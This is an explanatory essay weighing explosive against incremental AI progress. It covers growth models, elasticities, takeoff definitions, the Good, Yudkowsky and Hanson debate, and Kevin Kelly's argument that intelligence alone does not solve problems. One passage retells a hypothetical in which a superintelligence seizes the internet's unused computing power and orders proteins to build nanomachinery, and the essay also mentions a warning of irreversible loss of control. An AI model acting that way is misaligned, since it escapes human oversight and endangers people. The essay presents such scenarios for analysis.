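# Will AI progress be explosive or incremental? The argument that intelligence alone does not solve real-world problems

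## What "explosion" and "incremental" mean

Researchers, economists and company executives disagree about how quickly artificial intelligence will improve and how quickly the world will change as a result. Some expect an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Others expect incremental change. They think AI will keep improving, but that its effects will arrive at roughly the pace of earlier technologies, because solving real problems takes more than intelligence.

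The disagreement sharpened in 2026, when AI systems outperformed experts on many tests but daily life had changed little. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* describes models that finish complex, hours-long tasks with little supervision, and an economy whose output had changed far less. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) says the economy "has not played along". According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), AI researchers and chief executives expect large effects on growth within decades or even years, while economists' papers suggest output about 4% higher by 2040.

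Part of this is a real dispute about facts. Part of it comes from people answering different questions.

### Three separate questions

The first question is whether AI capability accelerates itself. Capability means what an AI system can do on tasks that people give it, as measured by tests. The second is whether capability produces real-world effects, meaning changes outside the tests, such as patients cured, software that people use, or goods produced. The third is how suddenly either happens. A process that accelerates itself can still take decades, and a large effect can arrive suddenly without self-improvement.

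Crossing the speed of capability with the speed of effects gives four positions, and each is coherent.

| | Effects arrive fast | Effects arrive slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability rises fast** | AI improves AI, and the results soon remake industry and science | Test results soar, while clinics, firms and regulators change at their old pace |
| **Capability rises slowly** | AI barely improves, but firms quickly learn to use what already exists | AI is one more useful technology among many |

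The top right cell is the one people most often take for a contradiction. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe one way it could occur in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as skill at optimising the code and methods of AI research, from the "broad" capabilities needed for valuable work elsewhere. A system could rapidly get better at making AI training cheaper, and so help improve itself, without getting much better at other work in the economy.

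An unchanged economy is therefore weak evidence that capability has stalled, and a record test score is weak evidence that the economy is about to change. But higher output can pay for more computing power and data, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so slow economic effects may eventually hold capability back too.

### The shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the quantity always takes the same time to double. Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero. Singular growth is the special case in which the quantity would pass every finite level before some fixed date.

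Growth can reach infinity by a finite date if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Suppose a measure of capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, then in 1.5, and so on. The waiting times 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... sum to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit within that period. If the measure starts at 1, its level at the end of each doubling is 24/(24 − *t*), where *t* is the number of months since the start. This gives 2 at month 12, 4 at month 18 and 8 at month 21, and has no finite value at month 24. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff built a model of this kind in 1985, in which doublings of computing speed take two years, then one, then half a year, and speed reaches infinity after four years.

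Shrinking doubling times do not always lead to such a date. If successive doublings take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on), growth keeps speeding up, but the total time also grows without limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite. The table compares four quantities that all double in the first year.

| Growth | Rule | Time to grow about 1,000-fold | Time to grow about 1,000,000-fold |
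|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds the starting amount every 12 months | about 1,000 years | about 1,000,000 years |
| Exponential | doubles every 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| Faster than exponential, not singular | doublings take 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 ... months | about 35 months | about 43 months |
| Singular | doublings take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 ... months | 17 hours short of 24 months | one minute short of 24 months |

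*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the third row deserves much more attention than it gets. Standard economic models of AI progress leave it out because, in their usual equation, any growth faster than exponential is also singular. But improvement comes in rounds, and each round takes time because somebody or something has to design, train and test the next system. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, so singular growth is impossible however much each round adds. The paper gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. This growth is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity, even if the pattern continues indefinitely, though a reader of the older models might expect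 one.

Hardly anyone who uses singular models believes that capability will become infinite. The model must stop fitting before the date it gives for infinite capability, because some limit it leaves out will have taken over. Progress can also be alarmingly fast without the curve having an unusual shape. If AI made research run at ten times its former speed and nothing else changed, the curve would keep its shape and each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

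### Elasticity

Much of the argument over whether to expect explosive or incremental progress depends on what economists call elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If a bakery hires 1% more bakers, keeps the same ovens, and bakes 0.5% more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is 0.5. If the elasticity stays at 0.5, doubling the bakers yields about 41% more bread. At an elasticity of 1, it would double the bread, and at 2, it would quadruple it.

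Models of AI progress treat the speed of improvement as the output and the level the technology has already reached as the input. The usual equation is d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, where *A* is the level, *k* is a constant and the exponent *r* is the elasticity. Growth is linear when *r* = 0, exponential when *r* = 1, and singular when *r* is above 1. The 24-month example has an elasticity of 2, so each time the level doubles, the speed of improvement quadruples. In the richer models of Cunningham and colleagues, too, progress keeps accelerating by itself only while the elasticities of all the feedback loops add up to more than 1.

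Elasticities can change as different inputs run short. Another baker adds a lot to a bakery's output while it has spare ovens, but almost nothing once the ovens are full. An elasticity measured this year may therefore not hold in two years.

### Recursive self-improvement and its stronger relatives

"Recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. In a note on the website of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two researchers who co-wrote the *Economics* paper describe three ways they have seen the term used. Some writers apply it to any feedback in which AI helps make better AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and still others for improvement that is fully autonomous. Recursive self-improvement is already under way in the first sense, since AI systems write code for their successors, but in the third sense it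 would require AI that can do all the work of improving AI.

The broad sense, in which AI systems contribute to making better AI systems, is useful because it leaves open how strong the effect is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adopts it, and explicitly includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Cunningham and colleagues use a stronger term, "self-sustaining acceleration", for when AI systems suffice to speed up AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute (the computing power that goes into building a model). The condition about inputs matters in practice because a steep capability curve that companies achieve by spending more on chips every year does not, by itself, show self-sustaining acceleration.

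Automating AI research is another distinct condition. Even if AI matched human researchers at equal cost, progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI's ability to find them.

The use of "intelligence explosion" varies just as much. The term usually means a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for singular growth, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. Someone who denies an explosion in this strict sense may still expect AI to improve very quickly.

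### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and "fast" and "slow" refer to its length. Writers differ on how long fast and slow takeoffs last and on when takeoff starts and ends. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

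In February 2018, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output instead of machine ability. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought a crude version of human-level AI would be easier to build than a good one and have almost as large an impact. Weaker systems should therefore transform the economy before the strongest ones exist, so a "slow" takeoff would change the world sooner than believers in a fast takeoff expect.

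Christiano's slow takeoff is also slow only by comparison with a fast one. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year. US growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and at that rate doubling takes 35 years. Someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology therefore expects much slower change than someone who expects a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, even though both might use the word "slow".

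The online discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* brings out a weakness in the test, which is that AI can develop steadily and still fail it. A reply there, apparently Christiano's own, gives a model in which AI fully substitutes for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays near 100 and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100 to 300 and the total from 200 to 400. Four years earlier AI output was about 1, so the total had already nearly doubled, from 101 to 200, and modest growth in human output completes the doubling. This counts as slow. Now suppose AI output grows tenfold a year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 12.5 to 125, and before that year AI had added only an eighth to the economy. This counts as fast, although AI output grows just as smoothly as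 in the first case. The reply's writer had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, and put most of it on worlds close to the boundary between slow and fast.

Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, returned to measuring ability. He estimates the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could automate 100%. He explains in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* that the result depends on which tasks are counted. For tasks across the whole world economy, he gave about a 50% chance that this takes under three years, assuming human-level AI arrives by 2100. For the tasks of AI research alone, he gave about 30%. He expects AI research to be past 20% by the time the wider economy reaches it, so the period measured for the economy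 starts later and is shorter. These are one forecaster's judgements, but they differ only because they count different tasks.

AI progress can be smooth and still be fast. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares Davidson's scenario to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the next but the slope is too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

### When the unit decides the verdict

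Even with an agreed definition, the same progress can look steady or explosive depending on the scale. For example, chess programs' ratings have risen in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. But Elo is logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. The programs have therefore improved exponentially when measured by those odds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses this example to argue that no fact about chess determines which description is right.

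General measures of AI have the same problem. Some trackers combine many tests into an index. METR reports a time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose task length doubles with every 5 points on an index. If the index rises 10 points a year, it plots as a straight line, while the task length for the same systems quadruples every year. Sceptics and enthusiasts can therefore both support their views with accurate charts of the same progress.

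It is harder to create or remove singular growth by changing the scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. But it can still happen when a measure has a natural ceiling in other units. If a system fails on one task in 10, then one in 100, then one in 1,000, its average run between failures grows tenfold each time, while its success rate rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. If it stopped failing altogether, its average run would be infinite and its success rate would be 100%. The time horizon behaves somewhat like the average run between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still lack abilities the test leaves out, such as learning on the job.

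### What to ask of a claim

Anyone who calls AI progress explosive or incremental should say what is growing, in what unit, and whether it is a measure of AI capability or of change in the world outside tests. For claims about capability, it also matters which inputs grew over the same period, because capability that rises with spending on chips may level off when the spending does. Claims about takeoff need a defined start and end point.

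Both camps tend to claim more than the evidence supports. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the feedback. Measurements over a few years therefore can't confirm or rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about what comes next. An elasticity above 1 over some period is evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is evidence against it, but data from a later period can reverse either conclusion.

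## The argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good made the original case in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and argued in a few lines that such a machine would lead to an intelligence explosion. The numbered steps below set out his argument.

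1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. *Unstated:* each improvement makes the next one at least as easy.
6. Machine intelligence therefore explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good's conclusion that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow depends on the unstated premise. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

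The "at least as easy" premise can hold even if the problems get harder, as long as the designer's ability grows at least as fast as their difficulty. A designer who is twice as able needs the same time as before to solve a problem that is twice as hard. Most of the serious argument since 1965 has been about whether ability would grow that fast.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Good's argument leaves open how long the explosion would take and where it would happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about both questions on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky is a writer on AI who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and Hanson is an economist at George Mason University.

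Yudkowsky expected one project to produce an AI that could rewrite its own code and would become far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours. Part of his evidence was that natural selection turned an ape's brain into a human one without an enormous change in size or design, yet the gain in ability was huge. He therefore saw no sign that returns to better brains fall steeply near the human level. He also thought recursion made AI unlike earlier technologies. People have improved their tools and institutions for thousands of years with brains that stayed much the same, whereas an AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer. In his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* he argued that such a process should either stall quickly or accelerate sharply, because steady progress would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

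Hanson also expected growth to speed up, but across the whole economy. In *Economics of the Singularity*, an article from the same year, he described foraging, farming and industry as successive modes of growth, each with a much shorter doubling time than the last. Machine intelligence might start another, in which world output doubles in a week to a month instead of about 15 years. He thought intelligence was an accumulation of many small tools and pieces of knowledge, and doubted that one team could out-produce a world whose members copy and trade improvements. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who built tools to help his group build better tools. The group did important work but never came close to dominating the economy. Yudkowsky replied that this feedback loop was too weak, because human brains still did most of the work and the tools left them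 unchanged.

Hanson denied that one project would leave everybody else behind, but he didn't rule out extremely fast change, so "gradual" is a misleading label for his side. An economy that doubles every month, for example, grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Historical examples couldn't settle the dispute, since no earlier technology had done most of the work of improving itself.

### The loop as an equation

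Cunningham and colleagues turn Good's unstated premise into a condition that companies could in principle measure. Their baseline model links three quantities:

- **Algorithmic efficiency**, *A*, rises when developers need less computing power to train a system to a given ability. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.
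- **Capability**, *C*, depends on algorithmic efficiency and on the computing power that goes into training.
- **Research output**, d*A*/d*t*, is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency improves. It depends on human researchers, on *C* (because AI systems help with the research) and on *A* itself.

Two feedback loops connect these quantities. In the self-feedback loop, efficiency affects research output directly, because past discoveries may supply methods for making new ones or may have used up the easy ones. In the core loop, higher efficiency makes AI more capable, which then raises research output.

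The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% more efficiency brings 0.8% more capability, and 1% more capability brings 0.5% more research output, then the core loop turns 1% more efficiency into 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4% more research output. With human labour and computing power fixed, progress accelerates by itself when

(elasticity of research output to efficiency) + (elasticity of research output to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1.

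The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of efficiency is research output divided by the current level of efficiency. When efficiency rises by 1%, the growth rate goes up if research output rises by more than 1% and goes down if it rises by less.

Suppose the self-feedback elasticity is 0.4. With the core loop above, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress fizzles out. If AI became twice as useful to research, so that 1% more capability brought 1% more research output, the total would be 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 1.2, and progress would accelerate. The table shows what those totals imply if the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and the elasticities stay constant.

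| | Total 0.8 | Total 1.0 | Total 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| First 1,000-fold gain | about 20 years | about 10 years | about 6 years |
| Next 1,000-fold gain | about 81 years | about 10 years | about 17 months |

"Fizzling out" is a relative term here, since efficiency in the left-hand column still grows without limit, only at an ever lower percentage rate.

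The table supports part of what Yudkowsky said, because only a total of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth. But growth can look steady for a very long time if the total is close to 1. At a total of 1.05, efficiency has to improve about a millionfold before its doubling time halves. If the real total is near 1, people could follow the progress as it happened, even though efficiency eventually becomes infinite in the equation.

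### Why automating research is not enough

The condition does not require AI to do all the research, and it may not be met even if AI does. Suppose AI systems run every step of AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, it takes one and a half times as long, so research slows down even though it is fully automated.

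Automation could still bring a burst of progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large an AI workforce one company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing OpenAI's daily output by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers employed by the few companies that build the most capable systems. The paper says its estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

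The estimate assumes that future expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's, which may be optimistic. But even a much smaller jump in the workforce could speed up research sharply for a while. If the condition failed, research would then slow down from that faster pace. A period of very rapid progress after automation would therefore not show that progress had become self-sustaining.

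Progress can also meet the condition today and fail it later, because elasticities change. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" when AI speeds up some parts of training and not others. Suppose training needs two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 to 55, but no improvement can cut it below 50. Some algorithms are also close to their limits. If the code that runs a chip's arithmetic already uses half of what the chip can do, it can become at most twice as fast.

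They expect AI to boost research most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new model architectures. They roughly estimate that the feedback loop as a whole has so far been too weak for an intelligence explosion. Each additional point on the capability index raises research productivity by about 9%, short of the 15% required, though the 9% figure seems to be rising.

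### How long each round takes

These equations treat progress as continuous, with every small gain feeding back immediately. The philosopher Toby Ord drops that assumption in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the time taken by one round of the feedback loop the generation time, and proves that growth is singular only if, over infinitely many rounds, the generation times add up to a finite total and the total gains grow without limit.

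As with doubling times, it is not enough for generation times to shrink. They must shrink fast enough that their total is finite. The total is finite if each round takes half as long as the last, but not if the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Larger gains in each round can't make up for this. Ord describes a system whose capability grows by enormous multiples each round but never reaches a singularity, because its rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A system that adds only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to its capability reaches one if its rounds shrink very slightly faster. If the first round took a year, reaching the singularity would take about a century, so even singular growth needn't be quick.

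Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose every round takes three months however good the AI gets, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time falls from three months to about six weeks and then to about three weeks. But only four rounds fit into a year, so capability stays finite at every date.

Ord doubts that anyone can bring generation times close to zero. A new method of making chips may take decades, and a better main training run takes months. A better "scaffold", the software that surrounds a model and directs its work, may take seconds. But scaffolds are a small part of what makes AI good at research, and he expects their gains to run out unless the model improves too. He finds it plausible that progress would start on today's exponential path, speed up while AI replaced slow human steps, settle into a much steeper exponential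 once generation times could get no shorter, and then level off.

In the middle stretch of that path, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. Only a narrow range of continuous equations produces such growth. In one of them, the speed of improvement is proportional to *A* × log *A*, which might happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grew. If each round of improvement has a minimum length, all faster-than-exponential growth stays finite in this way.

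This rules out infinite capability, but progress could still be very fast. Suppose capability doubles in each round, and the rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then one month each after that. At month 24, when capability would have become infinite if the rounds had kept halving, it is 32 times its starting level. A year later it is more than 100,000 times its starting level.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

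The best evidence against Good's unstated premise comes from industries that have tried to improve at a steady pace. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that doubling chip density on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Agriculture and drug development showed a similar pattern. In the model's terms, the self-feedback elasticity in such industries is well below 1. Studies of software and AI algorithms have likewise found that the self-feedback loop can't sustain an acceleration on its own.

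François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, applied the same reasoning to science as a whole in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that science already improves itself, since discoveries supply the instruments, methods and computers for further discoveries, yet its progress looks roughly linear. Physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although the number of researchers doubled every couple of decades. He attributed this to harder problems, the growing difficulty of coordinating more people and the longer training that newcomers need.

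Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, replied on the blog Windows on Theory, agreeing with Chollet that the people who changed history seldom did so through intelligence alone. He disagreed about science, which he thinks has been accelerating because its results feed back into it. Computer simulations help physicists, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. Barak also thought that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough, though he expected the acceleration to continue through better tools rather than simulated geniuses.

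Neither man offers a unit for scientific progress, and without one it is hard to say whether physics advanced linearly. Chollet's point about researchers is still serious, because if their number grows exponentially while the rate of progress only holds steady, each researcher achieves less and less.

But the number of physicists depends on population growth, schooling and funding, and discoveries in physics don't directly increase it. In the AI loop, a more efficient algorithm would itself add researchers, because the same chips could run more copies of the AI. The history of science is therefore good evidence about the self-feedback loop but much weaker evidence about the core loop.

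Chan and colleagues compare how quickly ideas get harder to find with how quickly the AI workforce grows. Their measure is the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. When it is above 1, a fully automated workforce grows faster than its problems get harder, and progress accelerates. They cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and in two of the three areas the 90% range extends below 1.

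The paper then works out what the average of those estimates would imply if AI did all the research, no other bottleneck appeared and efficiency at first doubled every 4.5 months. Each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

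This calculation is most fragile where it depends on Ord's generation time. By the ninth doubling, efficiency doubles in about two weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more. A three-month round would have to improve efficiency about 64-fold to keep pace. Developers can shorten the rounds by upgrading an existing model instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much improvement this would allow.

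The estimates may also be too high. Taken literally, their average implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies research output by about 2.6, whereas economists usually assume that duplicated work keeps the figure at 2 or below. Computing power grew rapidly in the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips. Other omissions bias the estimates downward. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and they count researchers without allowing for the possibility that one brilliant researcher achieves what many mediocre ones can't. This evidence makes returns above 1 plausible but far from established.

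### Computing power for experiments

A larger AI workforce still has to test its ideas, which requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on the final training runs of its products, and the rest on experiments and other training.

Chan and colleagues report that if experiments must grow along with the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. More efficient algorithms don't remove this limit by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiment and the full-sized model in the same proportion. Developers then train larger models, and the experiments have to grow again.

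However, small experiments may be enough. Researchers already use results from very small models to predict how large ones will perform, and AI might improve those predictions or find advances that need no experiment. An attempt to measure how well research labour can replace experimental computing power was inconclusive. Small experiments could miss exactly the problems that matter at full scale.

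A related worry about training is that some algorithms bring large gains only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which an algorithm helps only up to the amount of computing power available to exploit it. If that amount is 100 units, raising algorithmic efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect without more computing power. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected computing power to keep growing. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different ones.

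AI companies can also use their revenue to buy chips, which would relieve the shortage. This adds another feedback loop, but it can run only as fast as people can build factories and data centres.

### Who expects an explosion now

Researchers who work on these questions mostly accept that AI could improve itself, but disagree about how far the process would go. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, and 20 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Yet 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as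 a possible limit. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies explained the difference by saying they had watched objections fail one after another, though some added that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies answer to investors and gain from exaggeration.

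The interviews are poor evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, seven of whom they found through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement and ten through contacts and recommendations. The answers are also a year old. But they bear on Hanson's expectation that improvements would spread. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release.

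The paper by Chan and colleagues, which appeared on 28 September 2026, shows how far the idea has moved into the mainstream. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They use "intelligence explosion" loosely, to mean AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less. They describe a "coherent pathway" to one that fits the existing evidence, but do not predict one. They think productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They concede that their evidence on tasks that resist automation is indirect, and that they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold progress back. The signatures show that people inside and outside the companies take the possibility seriously,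 but they add no new measurement of the feedback loop.

Others make bolder claims in looser language. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that leading AI developers believed they had reached "the singularity", meaning the moment when machines begin to speed up their own development. That is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, and it could happen with the total elasticity well below 1. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano, who had long expected a relatively gradual takeoff, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That risk doesn't require a sudden jump in capability.

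*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends the argument beyond AI research, claiming that AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Good's premises concern only the design of machines, so they can't support that claim on their own. Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They write that even AI that surpassed people in general might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory compliance all take time.

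## The argument that intelligence alone does not solve problems

Chan and colleagues' doubt about experiments, supply chains and regulation is much older than their paper. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, wrote the best-known version in *Thinkism*, posted on his blog The Technium on 29 September 2008. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems.

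Kelly was answering a story about the Singularity, in which an AI smarter than people keeps making itself smarter and soon solves every technical problem. He quoted a version from the Singularity Institute, an organisation that wanted to bring this about. In it, a new superintelligence takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours and learns to design artificial proteins a few hours later. It emails its orders to laboratories that make proteins for customers, and a courier delivers the proteins two days later. Once mixed, they assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced machinery. With Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, AI has since become very good at predicting how proteins fold, but the rest of the story has not happened.

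Kelly thought machines smarter than people were probably possible, and that one might well exist by 2045. But he expected "not much" to happen the day after it appeared, because he thought people who predicted rapid change were confusing intelligence with work. He argued that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because the literature lacks the necessary facts. No AI could study the records of past nuclear experiments and have a fusion reactor running the next day. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because processes in cells take time, and researchers who model a cell on a computer still have to check the model against a real one.

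He had "no doubt" that AI would speed up science, hoped the effect would be large, and expected AI to generate questions that no human would ask.

### What Kelly changed later

*The Thinkism Fallacy*, an undated restatement on the same blog, shifts some of the emphasis from the need for experiments to the need for mental qualities other than intelligence. Kelly argues that IQ is overrated in science and that imaginative or persistent researchers often succeed where the smartest fail. He expects AI to make intelligence a commodity, while people continue to supply imagination, intuition and perseverance.

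This addition is weaker than the original argument. A machine that never tires has plenty of perseverance, and many people would consider imagination part of intelligence. If "intelligence" means only what an IQ test measures, Kelly is probably right, but then his point hardly applies to AI systems that can also plan and invent. His examples of cells and colliders remain valid under any definition.

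Kelly's *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) lists thinkism as the last of five assumptions behind the belief in superhuman AI. It also disputes that intelligence is a single quantity, that minds can be fully general, that silicon can affordably reproduce human thought, and that intelligence can grow without limit. Against thinkism, Kelly argues that a simulation can run faster than the thing it represents only by leaving something out, and that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. He adds that building better minds also takes data, experiments, and trial and error, so nobody should expect an AI to reach the next level of intelligence merely by thinking about it. The argument over computing power for AI experiments is a more precise version of this objection.

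Kelly also claims that AI's inputs were growing exponentially while its abilities were not. He quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who told him that each further level of ability takes exponentially more computation. But "levels" may be a scale like chess ratings, on which exponential improvement looks like a straight line, so the quote doesn't show that ability was growing slowly.

Kelly had softened his conclusion by then. He still called superhuman AI a myth, but he admitted that he could be wrong and supported work on making AI friendly. He also predicted that AI would "touch and remake everything in our lives" by the end of the century.

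### The argument in five premises

Kelly never set his argument out formally, and later writers have added to it. In its full form it has five premises.

1. Many problems turn on facts that nobody has yet recorded, and collecting them takes time.
2. Some uncertainty remains however well anyone reasons.
3. Some problems need new ideas, which knowledge and skill in reasoning may not supply.
4. Results depend on steps that greater intelligence does not speed up.
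5. People and institutions have to adopt a result before it changes much.

The conclusion is that large gains in intelligence bring smaller and later gains in the world.

Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute, writing in the Taipei Times in 2026, supports the fourth premise with a historical example. When Henry Ford began to mass-produce cars, delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to see his factories. They could not get the know-how they wanted from blueprints, because it lay in the routines, the order of the work and the way people on the shop floor solved problems each day. Frey thinks much useful knowledge is still of this kind. Companies could try to capture it with cameras and sensors, but workers might not cooperate, and European privacy law would be an obstacle.

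In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama illustrates the fifth premise with a suggestion he heard from an engineer at a leading AI firm, that human-level AI could bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more for water, unionised workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers object to torn-up streets, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some places armed gangs buy water cheaply, resell it at extortionate prices and threaten anyone who interferes.

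The five premises limit the gains from intelligence in different ways. Waiting for experiments, construction or public consent delays a gain but does not necessarily reduce it. A drug that reaches patients after ten years of trials can cure them just as well. Uncertainty that no reasoning can remove makes some gains permanently smaller. A missing idea can delay a result or prevent it.

A "smaller" effect could still be very large. If the elasticity of discovery to research ability were 0.5, a hundredfold rise in ability would bring ten times as many discoveries. Because the premises refer only to "some" and "many" problems, they don't establish how much the world would change. That depends on how many valuable problems they cover and how badly each one is held up.

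### How strong is the claim?

People who say that intelligence doesn't solve problems may mean only that it is not sufficient, which nearly everyone accepts. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly that expects superintelligence to transform the world, grants that scientific progress requires experiments. This point is enough to refute the story of the two-day nanotechnology delivery, but it doesn't settle what would happen over ten years.

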